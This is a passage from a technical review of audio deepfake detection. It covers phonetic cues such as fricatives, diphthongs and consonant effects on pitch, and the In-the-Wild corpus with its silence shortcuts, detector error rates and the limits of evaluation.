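On single measurements, the newer systems deviate less in fricatives but more in nasals. Stops have become harder to classify, with an AUC of 0.79 for the cloning systems and 0.84 for the older ones, while classification of fricatives has barely changed. Across all systems, the equal error rate was 12% for a single fricative and 25% for a single stop.

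Fricatives from the newer systems are easy to classify even though each measurement differs so little. Bhyravajjula and colleagues did not test why, but the generators may combine the properties wrongly. If louder "s" sounds also have flatter spectra in human speech, a generator could match the usual range of both properties and still produce loud sounds with peaked spectra. A classifier could learn to detect that combination.

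The lead of fricatives over other sounds also depends on the measurements used. The researchers measured noise in the obstruents and resonance in the nasals and approximants. When they used the same general description of the spectrum for every class, the AUC was 0.98 for fricatives and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the other classes.

VITS, which dates from 2021, was the hardest to detect of the systems that imitated VCTK speakers. Its AUC was lower than that of any cloning system in all five classes of consonant, for example 0.93 for fricatives and 0.62 for nasals. But VITS was trained on many recordings of these same speakers, possibly including the test sentences, while the cloning systems had one recording of each speaker, so the comparison can't show whether generators have improved since 2021.

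Another cloning system, XTTS, produces some stops with different timing from human speech. Tanner, Shinohara and Chiu (2025), in *Language-specific phonetic realisation of stop voicing contrasts in English and Japanese*, cloned eight English and 13 Japanese speakers and measured voice onset time, the interval between the release of a stop and the start of vocal-fold vibration. In English "b", "d" and "g", this interval was 10 to 19 ms, about the same as in human speech. In "p", "t" and "k", it was 17 to 36 ms, well below the 40 to 60 ms in earlier studies of human speakers. Japanese voiceless stops were also too short. Those earlier studies used different speakers and sentences, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with the speakers' own recordings.

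### From matched recordings to unknown ones

Matched comparisons are a good way to test whether a generator reproduces a particular voice. The speaker, the words and usually the recording conditions are the same, which leaves few other explanations for an average difference. But a classifier for one known speaker and one known system has a much easier task than a detector that receives a clip from the internet.

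Bhyravajjula and colleagues tested how well the classifiers worked on new speakers, systems and corpora. The average AUC of a fricative classifier fell from 0.96 to 0.86 on another VCTK speaker, and to 0.83 when the system also changed. Between VCTK and LJ Speech, it was 0.40 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The classifiers for nasals and approximants were already close to chance on another speaker from the same corpus.

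At least two cues differ in direction between the two corpora. Synthetic fricatives have more peaked spectra than human ones in LJ Speech, but flatter spectra in VCTK. The range between their strongest and weakest components is larger than in human fricatives in LJ Speech, but smaller in VCTK. The vowel-like "s" that all eight systems produced after training on LJ Speech is therefore not a general sign of synthesis.

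The human fricatives also differ between the two corpora in level, spectral tilt and peak frequency. Speakers account for some of this, but microphones and rooms probably contribute. If a generator reproduces a room's background noise imperfectly, its "s" will differ from the human one for reasons that have little to do with speech. A study with matched recordings can't provide an error rate for recordings from unknown speakers, rooms and generators, however many sounds it includes.

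### Divergence between human and synthetic phonemes

*PhonemeDF* (Nallaguntla, Fursule and colleagues, 2026) used four TTS systems and three voice converters to produce synthetic versions of 100 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech corpus. An automatic aligner marked every phoneme in the resulting 730 hours of human and synthetic speech. The researchers analysed 1,000 of the human recordings and their synthetic counterparts. They described each phoneme in several ways, including as 20 spectral coefficients and as the 1,024 numbers that represent the sound inside WavLM, a neural network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech.

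For every phoneme, they modelled the human and the synthetic examples as two bell curves in many dimensions and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D(P, Q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x) ÷ q(x)) dx

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probability densities of a sound x under the distributions P and Q. If a sound is twice as probable under P as under Q, its logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over sounds from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Since D(P, Q) and D(Q, P) usually differ, the researchers took the average of the two:

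D(symmetric) = ½ (D(human, synthetic) + D(synthetic, human))

When a single measurement follows two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the square of the gap between their means, measured in standard deviations. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.5, and a gap of two gives 2. Divergences of independent measurements add up, so many small differences across 1,024 numbers can produce a large total.

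In the WavLM description, the "zh" in "measure" had the highest divergence of all consonants, at least 39 for every generator and 83 for one. The "oy" in "boy" had the highest divergence of the vowels, at 15 to 46. The "t" and the short, weak vowel in "about" had divergences below 7. Nallaguntla and colleagues conclude that diphthongs (vowels that glide from one quality to another), fricatives and stops differ most from human speech. Fricatives and diphthongs stand out more in spectral measurements, and stops more in neural network representations.

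The exact ranking is doubtful because "zh" and "oy" are among the rarest sounds in English, while "t" and the weak vowel are among the most common. Fitting a bell curve in 1,024 dimensions requires estimating more than 500,000 variances and covariances, but "zh" probably occurs only about a hundred times in 1,000 recordings. With so few examples, even two sets of human recordings could seem far apart.

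Nallaguntla and colleagues expected phonemes with a higher divergence to be easier to classify. This held for the 20 spectral coefficients, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.88 for consonants. But with WavLM, consonants with a higher divergence were harder to classify for all seven generators. Rare sounds would explain this result, because a shortage of examples inflates the divergence and also gives the classifier less to learn from.

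Some of the divergence also reflects differences between the speakers, because the researchers used voices that came with the generators, or ten speakers from VCTK, instead of cloning the LibriSpeech speakers.

### Emotional speech

Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings*, avoided this mismatch. Two voice converters had turned two speakers' neutral recordings into angry, happy, sad and surprised speech. The researchers compared this converted speech with the same speakers' own emotional recordings of the same sentences, again using WavLM. Classifiers for single phonemes were right 65% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

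Phonemes with higher divergence tended to be easier to classify this time, but the correlation was statistically significant in only seven of 16 comparisons. Some test sets were also tiny. The accuracy for "oy" was always 75.0, 81.2, 87.5 or 93.8%, all multiples of one-sixteenth, so its test set probably had just 16 examples.

The divergence again seems to depend on how common a sound is, since it was 10 to 16 for "s" and 28 to 49 for the rarer "sh". Yet in Bhyravajjula and colleagues' evaluation, a synthetic "s" was easier to detect than a synthetic "sh". The evidence on diphthongs is better because some of them are common. In the emotional speech, the classifiers averaged 83% for the vowel in "say" and 76% for the vowel in "bit". The converters date from 2020 and 2021, so these results may not apply to newer ones.

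### Acoustic model or vocoder

Most of the systems in these comparisons use the same type of vocoder, HiFi-GAN, which could therefore be the source of flaws they share. In the LJ Speech comparison, however, some flaws differed between systems with this vocoder. Voiceless fricatives after a vowel were too loud in FastSpeech 2 (delta 0.47) and too quiet in a flow-based system called P-Flow (delta −0.44). A shared vocoder is unlikely to cause both errors.

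Bhyravajjula and colleagues also point to VITS, which has no separate vocoder but shows the same narrow spectral peaks. They conclude that the fault lies in what the network has learned about speech sounds. VITS is weak evidence for this, because the part of it that produces the waveform has the same design as HiFi-GAN.

Fullwood and Monrose (2026), in *Mind your [m]s, cross your [t]s*, tested seven of the vocoders without an acoustic model, giving them spectrograms computed from recordings of the LJ Speech reader. For each type of sound, they compared measurements such as energy, pitch and spectral tilt in the output with those in the original speech. If the two distributions differed significantly, they calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other.

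The vocoders introduced very little error. When TTS systems supplied the spectrograms instead and HiFi-GAN converted them to audio, the errors were substantial, especially in obstruents, nasals and some vowels. Most of the phonetic error therefore arises in the acoustic model. The vocoder may still add to the error if it handles an imperfect spectrogram badly, and it could leave traces that these measurements don't capture.

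Fullwood and Monrose also tested systems that they call voice cloning, and these reproduced nearly all sounds well. But at least two of them, FreeVC and kNN-VC, are voice converters, which start from human consonants, so the result doesn't show that cloning from text works as well. In *PhonemeDF*, FreeVC had one of the highest divergences for consonants in the 20 spectral coefficients, perhaps because the target voices there belonged to other speakers.

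All 23 generator configurations that Fullwood and Monrose tested reproduced f0 accurately. Yang and colleagues found that Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2 lost consonant effects in rare words, but the two results are compatible. Fullwood and Monrose compared the overall distribution of f0 in each class of sound, and a generator can match that distribution while raising the pitch in the wrong places.

### Phrasing and intonation across a sentence

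The placement of pitch movements is hard to score because people read the same sentence in different ways. Chan and Kuang (2025), in *Toward Objective and Interpretable Prosody Evaluation in Text-to-Speech*, therefore compared five TTS systems with five people's recordings of the same chapter of Jane Austen's *Emma*. For every word, they checked whether pitch, duration, loudness or voice quality reached a local peak. They counted a system as correct on a word if at least half of the readers made the same choice.

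They summarised the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall both when a system misses peaks and when it adds extra ones. OpenAI's tts-1 had the best duration score of the generators, 0.77, while most of the human readers scored at least 0.9. For pitch, tts-1 scored only 0.31, compared with 0.42 for Amazon Polly and 0.14 for VITS.

The gap between the systems and the human readers is probably somewhat overstated. Chan and Kuang also used a measure that penalises a reader almost only for disagreeing with everyone else, and every human reader got a perfect score on it for every property. Perfect scores over about 2,000 words are hard to explain unless the standard used to score each reader included that reader's own choices.

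Listeners also rated OpenAI's system less natural than any human reader, at 3.55 out of 5 compared with 3.77 for the lowest-rated human. About 63% of them took the OpenAI voice for a real person, compared with 76% to 83% for the human readers. But the ratings didn't follow the pitch scores, since Polly placed pitch peaks better than OpenAI's system and still had the lowest rating of all, 1.84. A voice can therefore sound human to most people even if its pitch peaks are often in unusual places.

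Shim, Yung and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Consistent Prosodic Patterns from Open-Source TTS Systems*, tested five text-to-speech systems on sentences in which punctuation marked different phrase boundaries. The systems did not reliably produce different boundaries, and further training on custom recordings helped only in some cases.

Misplaced boundaries and accents are hard to use as evidence that a single recording is synthetic, because human readers also differ in where they place them. To apply Chan and Kuang's method to a suspicious phone call, an examiner would need several people to say the same words, ideally in the same situation.

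## The In-the-Wild corpus and what a test on it can show

Researchers who generate their own test speech know which system produced it and can record a person saying the same words, but deepfakes in circulation come with neither the system's name nor a matching recording. In-the-Wild is a corpus of deepfakes collected online, together with genuine speech by the same people. It has become a standard test of whether a detector works outside the laboratory. The lowest error rates on it have fallen from over 30% in 2022 to below 2%. But its real and fake clips come from different recordings, so a detector may separate them by properties unrelated to the voice.

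### Composition

Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, built the corpus around 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities, past and present. They cut 17.2 hours of fake clips from 219 publicly available video and audio files that openly advertised deepfakes. They then collected about 20.7 hours of genuine speech by the same people from podcasts, speeches and similar material, and matched it to the fakes by hand. For a fake speech by Barack Obama, for instance, they looked for a real one with similar background noise, emotion and duration.

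The clips last 4.3 seconds on average. Müller and colleagues converted them all to a 16 kHz sampling rate, which preserves frequencies up to 8 kHz. They intended the corpus for testing detectors, not training them.

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, count 19,963 real and 11,816 fake clips. Dividing the hours of audio by these counts gives an average of 3.7 seconds for real clips and 5.2 seconds for fake ones, so the clips were not matched for length.

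The labels are probably reliable, since the people who published the fakes said they were fake. But someone who shows off a deepfake is likely to pick a good one. Combei, Stan and colleagues (2025) listened to samples for *Unmasking real-world audio deepfakes* and found no major flaws such as mispronunciations, which suggested to them that the makers had selected or corrected the output.

The sample is also effectively smaller than its clip count, because clips from the same source file usually share a generator and a recording history. Each file supplied 54 fake clips on average, and each person's fakes come from fewer than four files. Elabid and Arar partly accounted for this by resampling whole speakers instead of single clips when they estimated uncertainty. For one detector with an EER of 21.0%, the 95% interval ran from 15.6% to 27.0%.

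### The 2022 test

Müller and colleagues rebuilt twelve detector designs from earlier papers and trained them on ASVspoof 2019, a dataset from a public challenge in detecting fake speech. Its real recordings come from the VCTK corpus, whose speakers read in a studio, and its fakes come from 19 synthesis and conversion algorithms. Eight of the designs work on spectrograms, and the researchers tried three kinds with each. The other four work on the raw waveform. The researchers tried every version with both full-length and four-second input, which made 56 combinations.

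RawNet2, a waveform-based detector, had the lowest EER on In-the-Wild, at 33.9%. RawGAT-ST had the lowest EER on ASVspoof 2019, at 1.2%, but its EER on In-the-Wild was 37.2%. More than 40 of the 56 combinations had an EER above 50%, and the highest was 91.1%.

Reversing the scores of the detector with a 91.1% EER would lower its EER to 8.9%, far below the lowest EER in the test. The detector had therefore learned a property that separates real from fake speech in both corpora, but in opposite directions, so that property can't be a flaw common to all synthetic speech.

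Müller and colleagues did not identify the property, but it could plausibly be recording quality. The real speech in ASVspoof 2019 was recorded cleanly in a studio, so a network could learn to treat clean audio as a sign of real speech. On In-the-Wild, it would then label a politician speaking in a noisy hall as fake and a synthetic voice with no room sound as real.

Values closer to 50% are harder to interpret. One design averaged 50.0% over three training runs, but with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points, so its scores were not random in at least one run. The design was trained on the same data from different starting values and apparently learned different cues, some of which indicated the wrong label.

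Training on more data of the same kind didn't help. When Müller and colleagues retrained RawNet2 on all of ASVspoof 2019, including the part normally reserved for testing, its EER on In-the-Wild was 33.1%. They concluded that researchers might have tailored their detectors too closely to one benchmark.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Combei and colleagues showed that a detector trained only on ASVspoof 2019 can do well on In-the-Wild. They used XLS-R, a self-supervised model with two billion parameters, pretrained on unlabelled speech in many languages. They left the model unchanged, averaged its features over each clip and trained a simple linear classifier on them. The EER was 7.3% with features from the last layer and 3.4% with features from the ninth of the model's 48 layers.

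Combei and colleagues then varied the training data. They tried every combination of seven datasets, and also tried discarding the examples closest to the classifier's decision boundary or furthest from it. The lowest EER, 1.70%, came from pooling all seven datasets and discarding 80% of the examples. They picked this version by its score on In-the-Wild itself, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

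Better training data can also make a small detector much more accurate. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 datasets of fake speech with five additional collections of real speech, and added noise, echo, compression and other distortions during training. The public version of AASIST, a network with only about 300,000 parameters, had an EER of 43.0% on In-the-Wild, which fell to 2.2% after training on this material.

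Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AUDETER*, followed a similar approach with over 4,500 hours of synthetic speech from 11 recent TTS systems and 10 vocoders. The first version of their paper reported an error rate of 4.17% on In-the-Wild, which the revised version lowered to 1.87%.

In July 2026, Lin and colleagues listed the results of 28 detectors on Speech-DF-Arena, a public ranking based on 14 test sets. Nine of the detectors had an EER below 2% on In-the-Wild, including a commercial detector from Hiya (0.67%), the openly available DF_Arena_1B (0.91%), and Lin and colleagues' own (1.32%). In October, *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported an EER of 3.14% on In-the-Wild for a detector that did best on average over five test sets.

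*MoLEx* (2025) has the lowest EER in the ranking, 0.034%. At that rate, it misclassifies about four fakes and seven genuine clips. But its EER is about 32% on two of the other test sets. Cui and colleagues suspect that it relies on high-frequency traces that noise or compression destroys.

Alternatively, the submitted version may have been trained on clips from In-the-Wild. MoLEx is designed to let developers adapt it to new kinds of data by retraining only some of its parts, and Cui and colleagues note that many systems in the ranking have undisclosed training data. In either case, 0.034% is a poor guide to how the detector would perform on unfamiliar recordings.

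Small differences between scores mean little. The detector XLS-R + SLS has an EER of 7.5% on In-the-Wild in the ranking, but *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for rerunning published detectors, reports 12.8% for it. That gap is larger than the one between the best and twelfth-best detectors in the ranking.

### What a score near 1% leaves open

In-the-Wild no longer separates good detectors from mediocre ones. Lin and colleagues first trained their detector by simply merging datasets of fake speech, and its EER was 1.4% on In-the-Wild and 19.7% on ASVspoof 5, a newer challenge set. Balanced sampling, more real speech and added distortions cut the EER on ASVspoof 5 to 1.4%, but the EER on In-the-Wild barely changed, at 1.3%. A version with a quarter of the layers did slightly better on In-the-Wild (0.9%) but worse on ASVspoof 5 (5.3%).

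A low EER is also a poor guide to the errors a user would see, because it assumes the best threshold for the test set, which can't be found without knowing which clips are fake. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a detector on In-the-Wild with the threshold that had given it an EER of 0.21% on ASVspoof 2019. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 11.2%, but at the old threshold it accepted only 0.3% of the fakes and rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. The detector still scored most real clips above most fakes, but nearly all scores had shifted downward.

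Zhou and Wang tried to correct the shift without labels. One method treated the top quarter of scores as real and the bottom quarter as fake, then set a new threshold between them. On In-the-Wild, this reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On a sample from ASVspoof 2021 in which 96% of the files were fake, both quarters consisted mostly of fakes, and the corrected detector accepted every file. A user who doesn't know how common fakes are can't tell in advance whether the correction will help or fail.

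### Newer real-world collections

Combei and colleagues collected a second corpus, AI4T, from 196 fake and 192 real videos in eight languages. Many of the fakes are political disinformation or financial scams, and others are entertainment. They had been identified as fake by journalists or in the videos' own descriptions. The detector with an EER of 3.4% on In-the-Wild had an EER of 27.4% on AI4T. With the best choice of training data and added distortions, the EER on AI4T fell to 10.2%.

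The age of the fakes probably accounts for part of the gap. When Combei and colleagues estimated speech quality with an automatic tool, the fakes in In-the-Wild scored about the same as those in ASVspoof 2019 and 2021, while those in AI4T scored higher. Clip length can't be the reason, since AI4T's ten-second clips give a detector more speech to analyze.

For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered 28.4 hours of real and fake speech in the voices of 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven social media platforms. They also trained one detector design on eight datasets. The best version had an EER of 27.7% on this corpus but only 3.6% on In-the-Wild.

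| Training data | Study | In-the-Wild | Newer corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Combei and colleagues | 3.4% | 27.4% (AI4T) |
| Seven datasets, pruned, with added distortions | Combei and colleagues | 1.9% | 10.2% (AI4T) |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Li and colleagues | 7.3% | 49.4% (ML-ITW) |
| SpeechFake | Li and colleagues | 2.6% | 32.9% (ML-ITW) |
| SpoofCeleb | Li and colleagues | 3.6% | 27.7% (ML-ITW) |

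Unfamiliar languages are not the main reason for the high error rates on ML-ITW. The detector ML_SSLFG had an EER of 5.1% on In-the-Wild, which is entirely in English, and 45.0% on the English part of ML-ITW. Newer generators and the processing that platforms apply to uploads are more likely causes, but Li and colleagues did not separate their effects.

Some of the difficulty may come from the corpus itself. Li and colleagues labelled some clips as fake because they checked the content against verified speeches and found it clearly out of character for the speaker. Such labels are less certain than those based on an open admission by the maker. The mix of real and fake speech also varies greatly between platforms. The YouTube part has 5,948 real and 531 fake clips, while the part from Douyin, a Chinese video platform, has 182 real and 1,149 fake ones. If a platform's processing shifts a detector's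 scores, a single threshold for all platforms will produce many errors. The figures for individual languages are also erratic. ML_SSLFG had an EER of 1.4% in Hebrew and 80.4% in French, perhaps because some languages have few clips.

A third collection, *Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), has 254 hours of speech from four media platforms. Xie and colleagues also found that detectors trained on public datasets did much worse on it. After they added part of it to the training data, the average EER over all their test sets was 3.54%. But that average doesn't show that the detector would work on the next collection. When Li and colleagues trained a detector on *Fake Speech Wild* alone, its EER was 48.0% on In-the-Wild, close to chance, and 36.8% on ML-ITW.

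All these collections come from video and social media platforms, so good results on them would not show how well a detector handles a fraudulent phone call.

### Silence as a shortcut

A shortcut is a difference between the real and fake files in a dataset that has nothing to do with synthesis. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review of the field, warns that machine learning will exploit shortcuts, making detectors look better than they are. The best-known example is the silence in ASVspoof 2019.

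Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the real recordings in this dataset have much more silence at the beginning and end than most of the fakes. Developers of TTS systems usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the systems produce little of it. The researchers gave a small network only the length of the silence before the first word in each file, and it reached an EER of 15.1%.

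Müller and colleagues then tested whether ordinary detectors use this cue. When they trimmed the silence from the training data, RawNet2's EER rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Another network, trained on untrimmed recordings, went from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed only the test recordings. Part of this increase may reflect the loss of legitimate evidence because, as they point out, real silence contains faint background and microphone noise that a generator may not reproduce. But the length of the silence depends only on how someone prepared the files.

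In-the-Wild has a difference in silence as well, but in the opposite direction. Elabid and Arar measured the silence at the start of each clip:

| Corpus | Median for real clips | Median for fake clips |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 (test part) | 0.77 s | 0.05 s |
| In-the-Wild | 0.00 s | 0.24 s |

A classifier trained on ASVspoof 2019 used only the silence at both ends of a file. Its EER was 19% to 23% on the test part of the same dataset and 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild, depending on how quiet audio had to be to count as silence. Relying on silence in this way would not help a detector on In-the-Wild and might hurt it slightly. No version of the classifier came near an EER of 91%, so the length of the silence alone can't explain the worst results of the 2022 test.

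Elabid and Arar also trained classifiers on features from WavLM and then trimmed only the test recordings. On ASVspoof 2019, the EER rose by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on which WavLM layer supplied the features. On In-the-Wild, it changed by at most 1.1 points.

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, looked for the same dependence inside two self-supervised models, XLS-R and HuBERT, before any training on fakes. They measured how consistently each artificial neuron responds to real speech and to fake speech. Taken over all neurons, the differences define a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. They found a second direction in the same way, by comparing the silence at the ends of the files with the rest. If θ is the angle between the two directions, the share of the real–fake difference that silence explains is

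share = cos² θ

The share is 100% if the directions coincide and 0% if they are at right angles. On ASVspoof 2019, it was 14.1% for XLS-R, which corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees, and 13.0% for HuBERT. On In-the-Wild, it was 0.3% for XLS-R and 0.5% for HuBERT, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

This measure can't establish a cause, because another property correlated with silence could produce the same overlap. Elabid and Arar's trimming experiment is more direct evidence and points the same way.

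A detector can still learn the shortcut from its training data. After Xiao and colleagues trained XLS-R further on ASVspoof 2019, the share on In-the-Wild rose from 0.3% to 9.9%. Training on the more varied ASVspoof 5 raised it only to 1.5%. Further training on ASVspoof 2019 raised HuBERT's share only to 1.6%, so the risk also depends on the model.

In-the-Wild still contains shortcuts. A detector trained on part of the corpus could learn that fakes begin with a quarter of a second of silence, and then do well on the rest for the wrong reason. Clip length is another possible shortcut, though it seems weak for detectors trained on other corpora. Elabid and Arar's classifier, which used only how far a clip fell short of four seconds, had an EER of 42% to 49% across all their test sets. In Xiao and colleagues' analysis, the distribution of energy over frequency bands explained more of the real–fake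 difference on In-the-Wild than silence did, about 3% to 5%. The differences in energy distribution could come from the generators, but also from microphones and compression.

### Measuring phonetic cues on the corpus

In-the-Wild is useful for phonetic research because its real and fake speech come from the same people. It has an average of 23 minutes of genuine and 18 minutes of fake speech per person, so researchers can compare a public figure's real vowels with the imitations, and a speaker's naturally high pitch won't distort the result. Measurements inside a vowel also exclude any silence at the edges of a clip. Yang and colleagues used the corpus for this reason when they extended their study of vowel pitch after consonants to deepfakes of public figures.

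Recording conditions are a bigger problem for such measurements than silence. Background noise and echo raise measured jitter and lower the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which makes a voice seem less regular. If the genuine speeches and interviews are noisier than the fakes, the real voices will seem more irregular, as they also would if generators smooth out the natural irregularity of the vocal folds. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare only clips with similar noise levels, or add the same noise to all clips and check whether the difference remains.

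Noise also makes pitch trackers fail more often, especially just after voiceless consonants. An effect of consonants on pitch could therefore appear weaker in the noisier group even if the speakers produced it normally. The 8 kHz limit matters more for fricatives, because the hiss of an "s" extends well above it and the corpus lacks that part.

The real and fake clips also contain different words, unlike the matched recordings in the controlled studies of consonants. A fake clip may have a politician reciting song lyrics while the real clip has the same politician answering questions, and these differences in style affect emphasis, speaking rate and pitch range. Müller and colleagues tried to match style and emotion, but they did so by ear and for whole recordings.

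Nobody outside the original makers knows which generators produced the fakes. Wang and colleagues consider the corpus unsuitable for fine-grained evaluation because of this and its small size. For pitch cues, the most important missing detail is whether a fake came from TTS or from voice conversion, which can carry over a human speaker's pitch. A weak difference between real and fake clips could mean that TTS systems reproduce the effect well, or that many of the fakes have human pitch.

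All the generators in In-the-Wild date from 2022 or earlier, before VALL-E and the voice-cloning systems that followed it, so a cue that works on the corpus may already be absent from the speech of current systems. Every clip is in English, so a test on the corpus can't show whether a cue would work in languages where consonants affect pitch more strongly or more weakly than in English.

The clips are also short. At a typical rate of four or five syllables per second, 4.3 seconds of speech contain about 20 vowels, of which perhaps a third follow a voiceless obstruent. Researchers can pool thousands of clips from In-the-Wild to get smooth averages, but a detector has to classify each clip from those few vowels.

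A phonetic cue's failure on In-the-Wild is more informative than its success. A cue could succeed because of noise, word choice or the weaknesses of a few old generators. But neural detectors now separate the real and fake clips almost perfectly, so the recordings contain enough information to tell them apart. If a phonetic measurement barely beats chance on fakes this old, it captures almost none of that information, and it is unlikely to do better on newer fakes unless voice conversion was hiding the effect.

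## The consonant-pitch test on In-the-Wild and what it says about one clip

Yang and colleagues ran their second experiment on In-the-Wild, a corpus of real and fake speech by 58 public figures. In the real recordings, vowels had a higher pitch after voiceless obstruents in both frequent and rare words. In the fakes, the difference was clear in frequent words but much weaker in rare ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could help detect synthetic speech, but they did not try to classify any recordings. A clip of a few seconds probably contains too few rare words for the cue to work.

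### Pitch across 58 voices

The first experiment involved a single voice, so the researchers could compare pitch in hertz. For the public figures, they converted each f0 value to a z-score, which is its distance from the speaker's average in standard deviations:

z = (f0 − speaker's mean) ÷ speaker's standard deviation

If a man's f0 averages 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 25 Hz, a vowel that starts at 145 Hz has a z-score of 1. For a woman with an average of 210 Hz and a standard deviation of 40 Hz, the same score corresponds to 250 Hz.

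Yang and colleagues ran the pitch tracker on the recordings twice, first to find each speaker's range and then to measure f0 within it. They also checked some files from every speaker by hand. They then added speaker terms to their statistical model, which gave each person a separate pitch curve for each group of consonants. This keeps one person's unusual intonation from distorting the common curves.

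In frequent words, f0 rose clearly after voiceless obstruents in both real and fake speech, and was flatter or lower after voiced obstruents and sonorants. In rare words, the three groups stayed distinct in real speech, but in the fakes their f0 curves moved closer together and the rise after voiceless obstruents became less consistent. The fakes still kept more of the effect than FastSpeech 2 did in the first experiment.

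The model has no term for whether a recording is real or fake, so Yang and colleagues can use it to test whether the consonant groups differ within real speech and within fake speech, but not whether that difference is larger in real speech. An effect can be statistically significant in one sample and not in another even if its size is nearly the same in both, especially if one is smaller or noisier. They give no vowel counts for this experiment. The loss in rare words is probably real, since it matches the first experiment, but its size is uncertain.

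They also don't specify whether a person's real and fake recordings shared one mean and standard deviation. If each had its own, the z-scores would exaggerate pitch movements in fakes with flat intonation and hide part of the loss.

### Why the effect was weaker than in LJ Speech

The consonant effect was weaker in the In-the-Wild recordings than in LJ Speech. Yang and colleagues think the main reason is variation among the speakers, who have different dialects and language backgrounds and speak in both formal and informal settings.

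The LJ Speech reader's pitch gap was unusually large, at about 50 Hz or 0.9 of her standard deviation, so most other speakers would probably have a smaller one. Variation between speakers wouldn't shrink the average by itself, because large effects offset small ones. If her unusually large gap explains the difference, the effect should be weaker in both real and fake speech, and in both frequent and rare words. Analysing one person in one setting should also give less noisy curves.

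The speakers' language backgrounds could raise or lower the average. In *Enhancement of laryngeal contrasts in non-native English clear speech*, two groups of non-native speakers had a larger pitch difference between vowels after voiceless and voiced English stops than native speakers did.

Speaking style affects the z-scores. A rise of 15 Hz is half a standard deviation for someone whose f0 has a standard deviation of 30 Hz, but only 0.3 standard deviations for someone whose f0 has a standard deviation of 50 Hz during a lively speech. The same politician should therefore have a smaller standardised effect at a rally than in a calm interview, even if the larynx does the same thing.

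Yang and colleagues also suggest that the generators behind the fakes may have been trained on much more speech than the 24 hours in LJ Speech, including many of the rare words. This would affect only the fakes. Their rare words should keep more of the consonant effect than those of FastSpeech 2, and the remaining loss should be mostly in names and very unusual words. Researchers could check this by training the same generator on 24, 240 and 2,400 hours of speech and comparing the same rare words each time. If the explanation is right, the cue was already weakening in fakes made by 2022.

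A partial effect could also come from voice conversions that copied human pitch. If so, those files should show the full effect in rare words, and the others should show little or none. If more training data is the reason, the partial loss should be spread more evenly across files. The average curves can't distinguish between these cases, but an analysis of each source file might.

### From average curves to a decision

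Yang and colleagues write that the missing effect in rare words "may serve as a reliable acoustic cue" for detection. Sun and colleagues, who all took part in the pitch study too, say more firmly in their survey that deviations in individual speech sounds provide reliable cues. That claim is still a hypothesis for consonant effects on pitch, because the experiment produced average curves and no error rate.

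A statistically significant difference can be almost useless for classification. With 1,000 vowels in each of two groups, as in the first experiment, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is enough for significance if the vowels are independent. A detector that classified single vowels by this difference would have an EER of 48%, barely better than guessing. Measuring more vowels would make the difference more certain without making any single vowel easier to classify. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) discusses the same problem in genetics, where variants can have a statistically significant association with a disease but predict poorly who will get it.

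Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, give a formula for the EER of two bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart:

EER = Φ(−d ÷ 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose the pitch rise in rare words is on average half a standard deviation larger in real speech than in fake speech. Yang and colleagues did not measure this value, and it is probably too high. Xu and Xu's laboratory results would imply a gap of 30 Hz at the start of the vowel for the LJ Speech reader, which is 0.55 of her standard deviation. After 40 ms, the gap would be only 0.2 standard deviations. The fakes in In-the-Wild also kept part of the effect, which makes the difference between real and fake speech even smaller.

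With d = 0.5, a single rare word gives an EER of Φ(−0.25), or 40%. Averaging over n independent words cancels some of the random variation. The standard deviation falls by a factor of √n while the gap between real and fake stays the same, so d grows by a factor of √n. With 16 words, d is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the EER is 16%. With 36 words, d is 3 and the EER is 7%.

### How many rare words a clip contains

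*Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation* (Yuan, Liberman and Cieri, 2006) measured speaking rates in American telephone calls. The average was between 152 and 170 words per minute in one corpus, depending on the topic, and 196 in another. At these rates, an average In-the-Wild clip of 4.3 seconds would have 11 to 14 words.

Few of the words in a clip will be rare. *Vocabulary Demands of Informal Spoken English Revisited* (2022) analysed 625 million words of dialogue from films, television programmes and soap operas. The 2,000 to 3,000 most frequent word families covered 95% of the dialogue, and 4,000 to 5,000 covered 98%. A word family includes related forms, such as "add", "adding" and "addition". Yang and colleagues defined rare words differently, as the lower half of a list of 14,387 individual words, but 5% is a reasonable guess for the share of rare words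 in ordinary speech.

A clip would then contain 0.5 to 0.7 rare words on average, and about half of all clips would contain none. The fake clips together would contain around 8,000, which is plenty for a smooth average curve.

The table shows how much speech the illustration would require at 160 words per minute, or eight rare words per minute.

| Independent rare words | d | EER | Speech needed |
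|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | 31% | 30 seconds |
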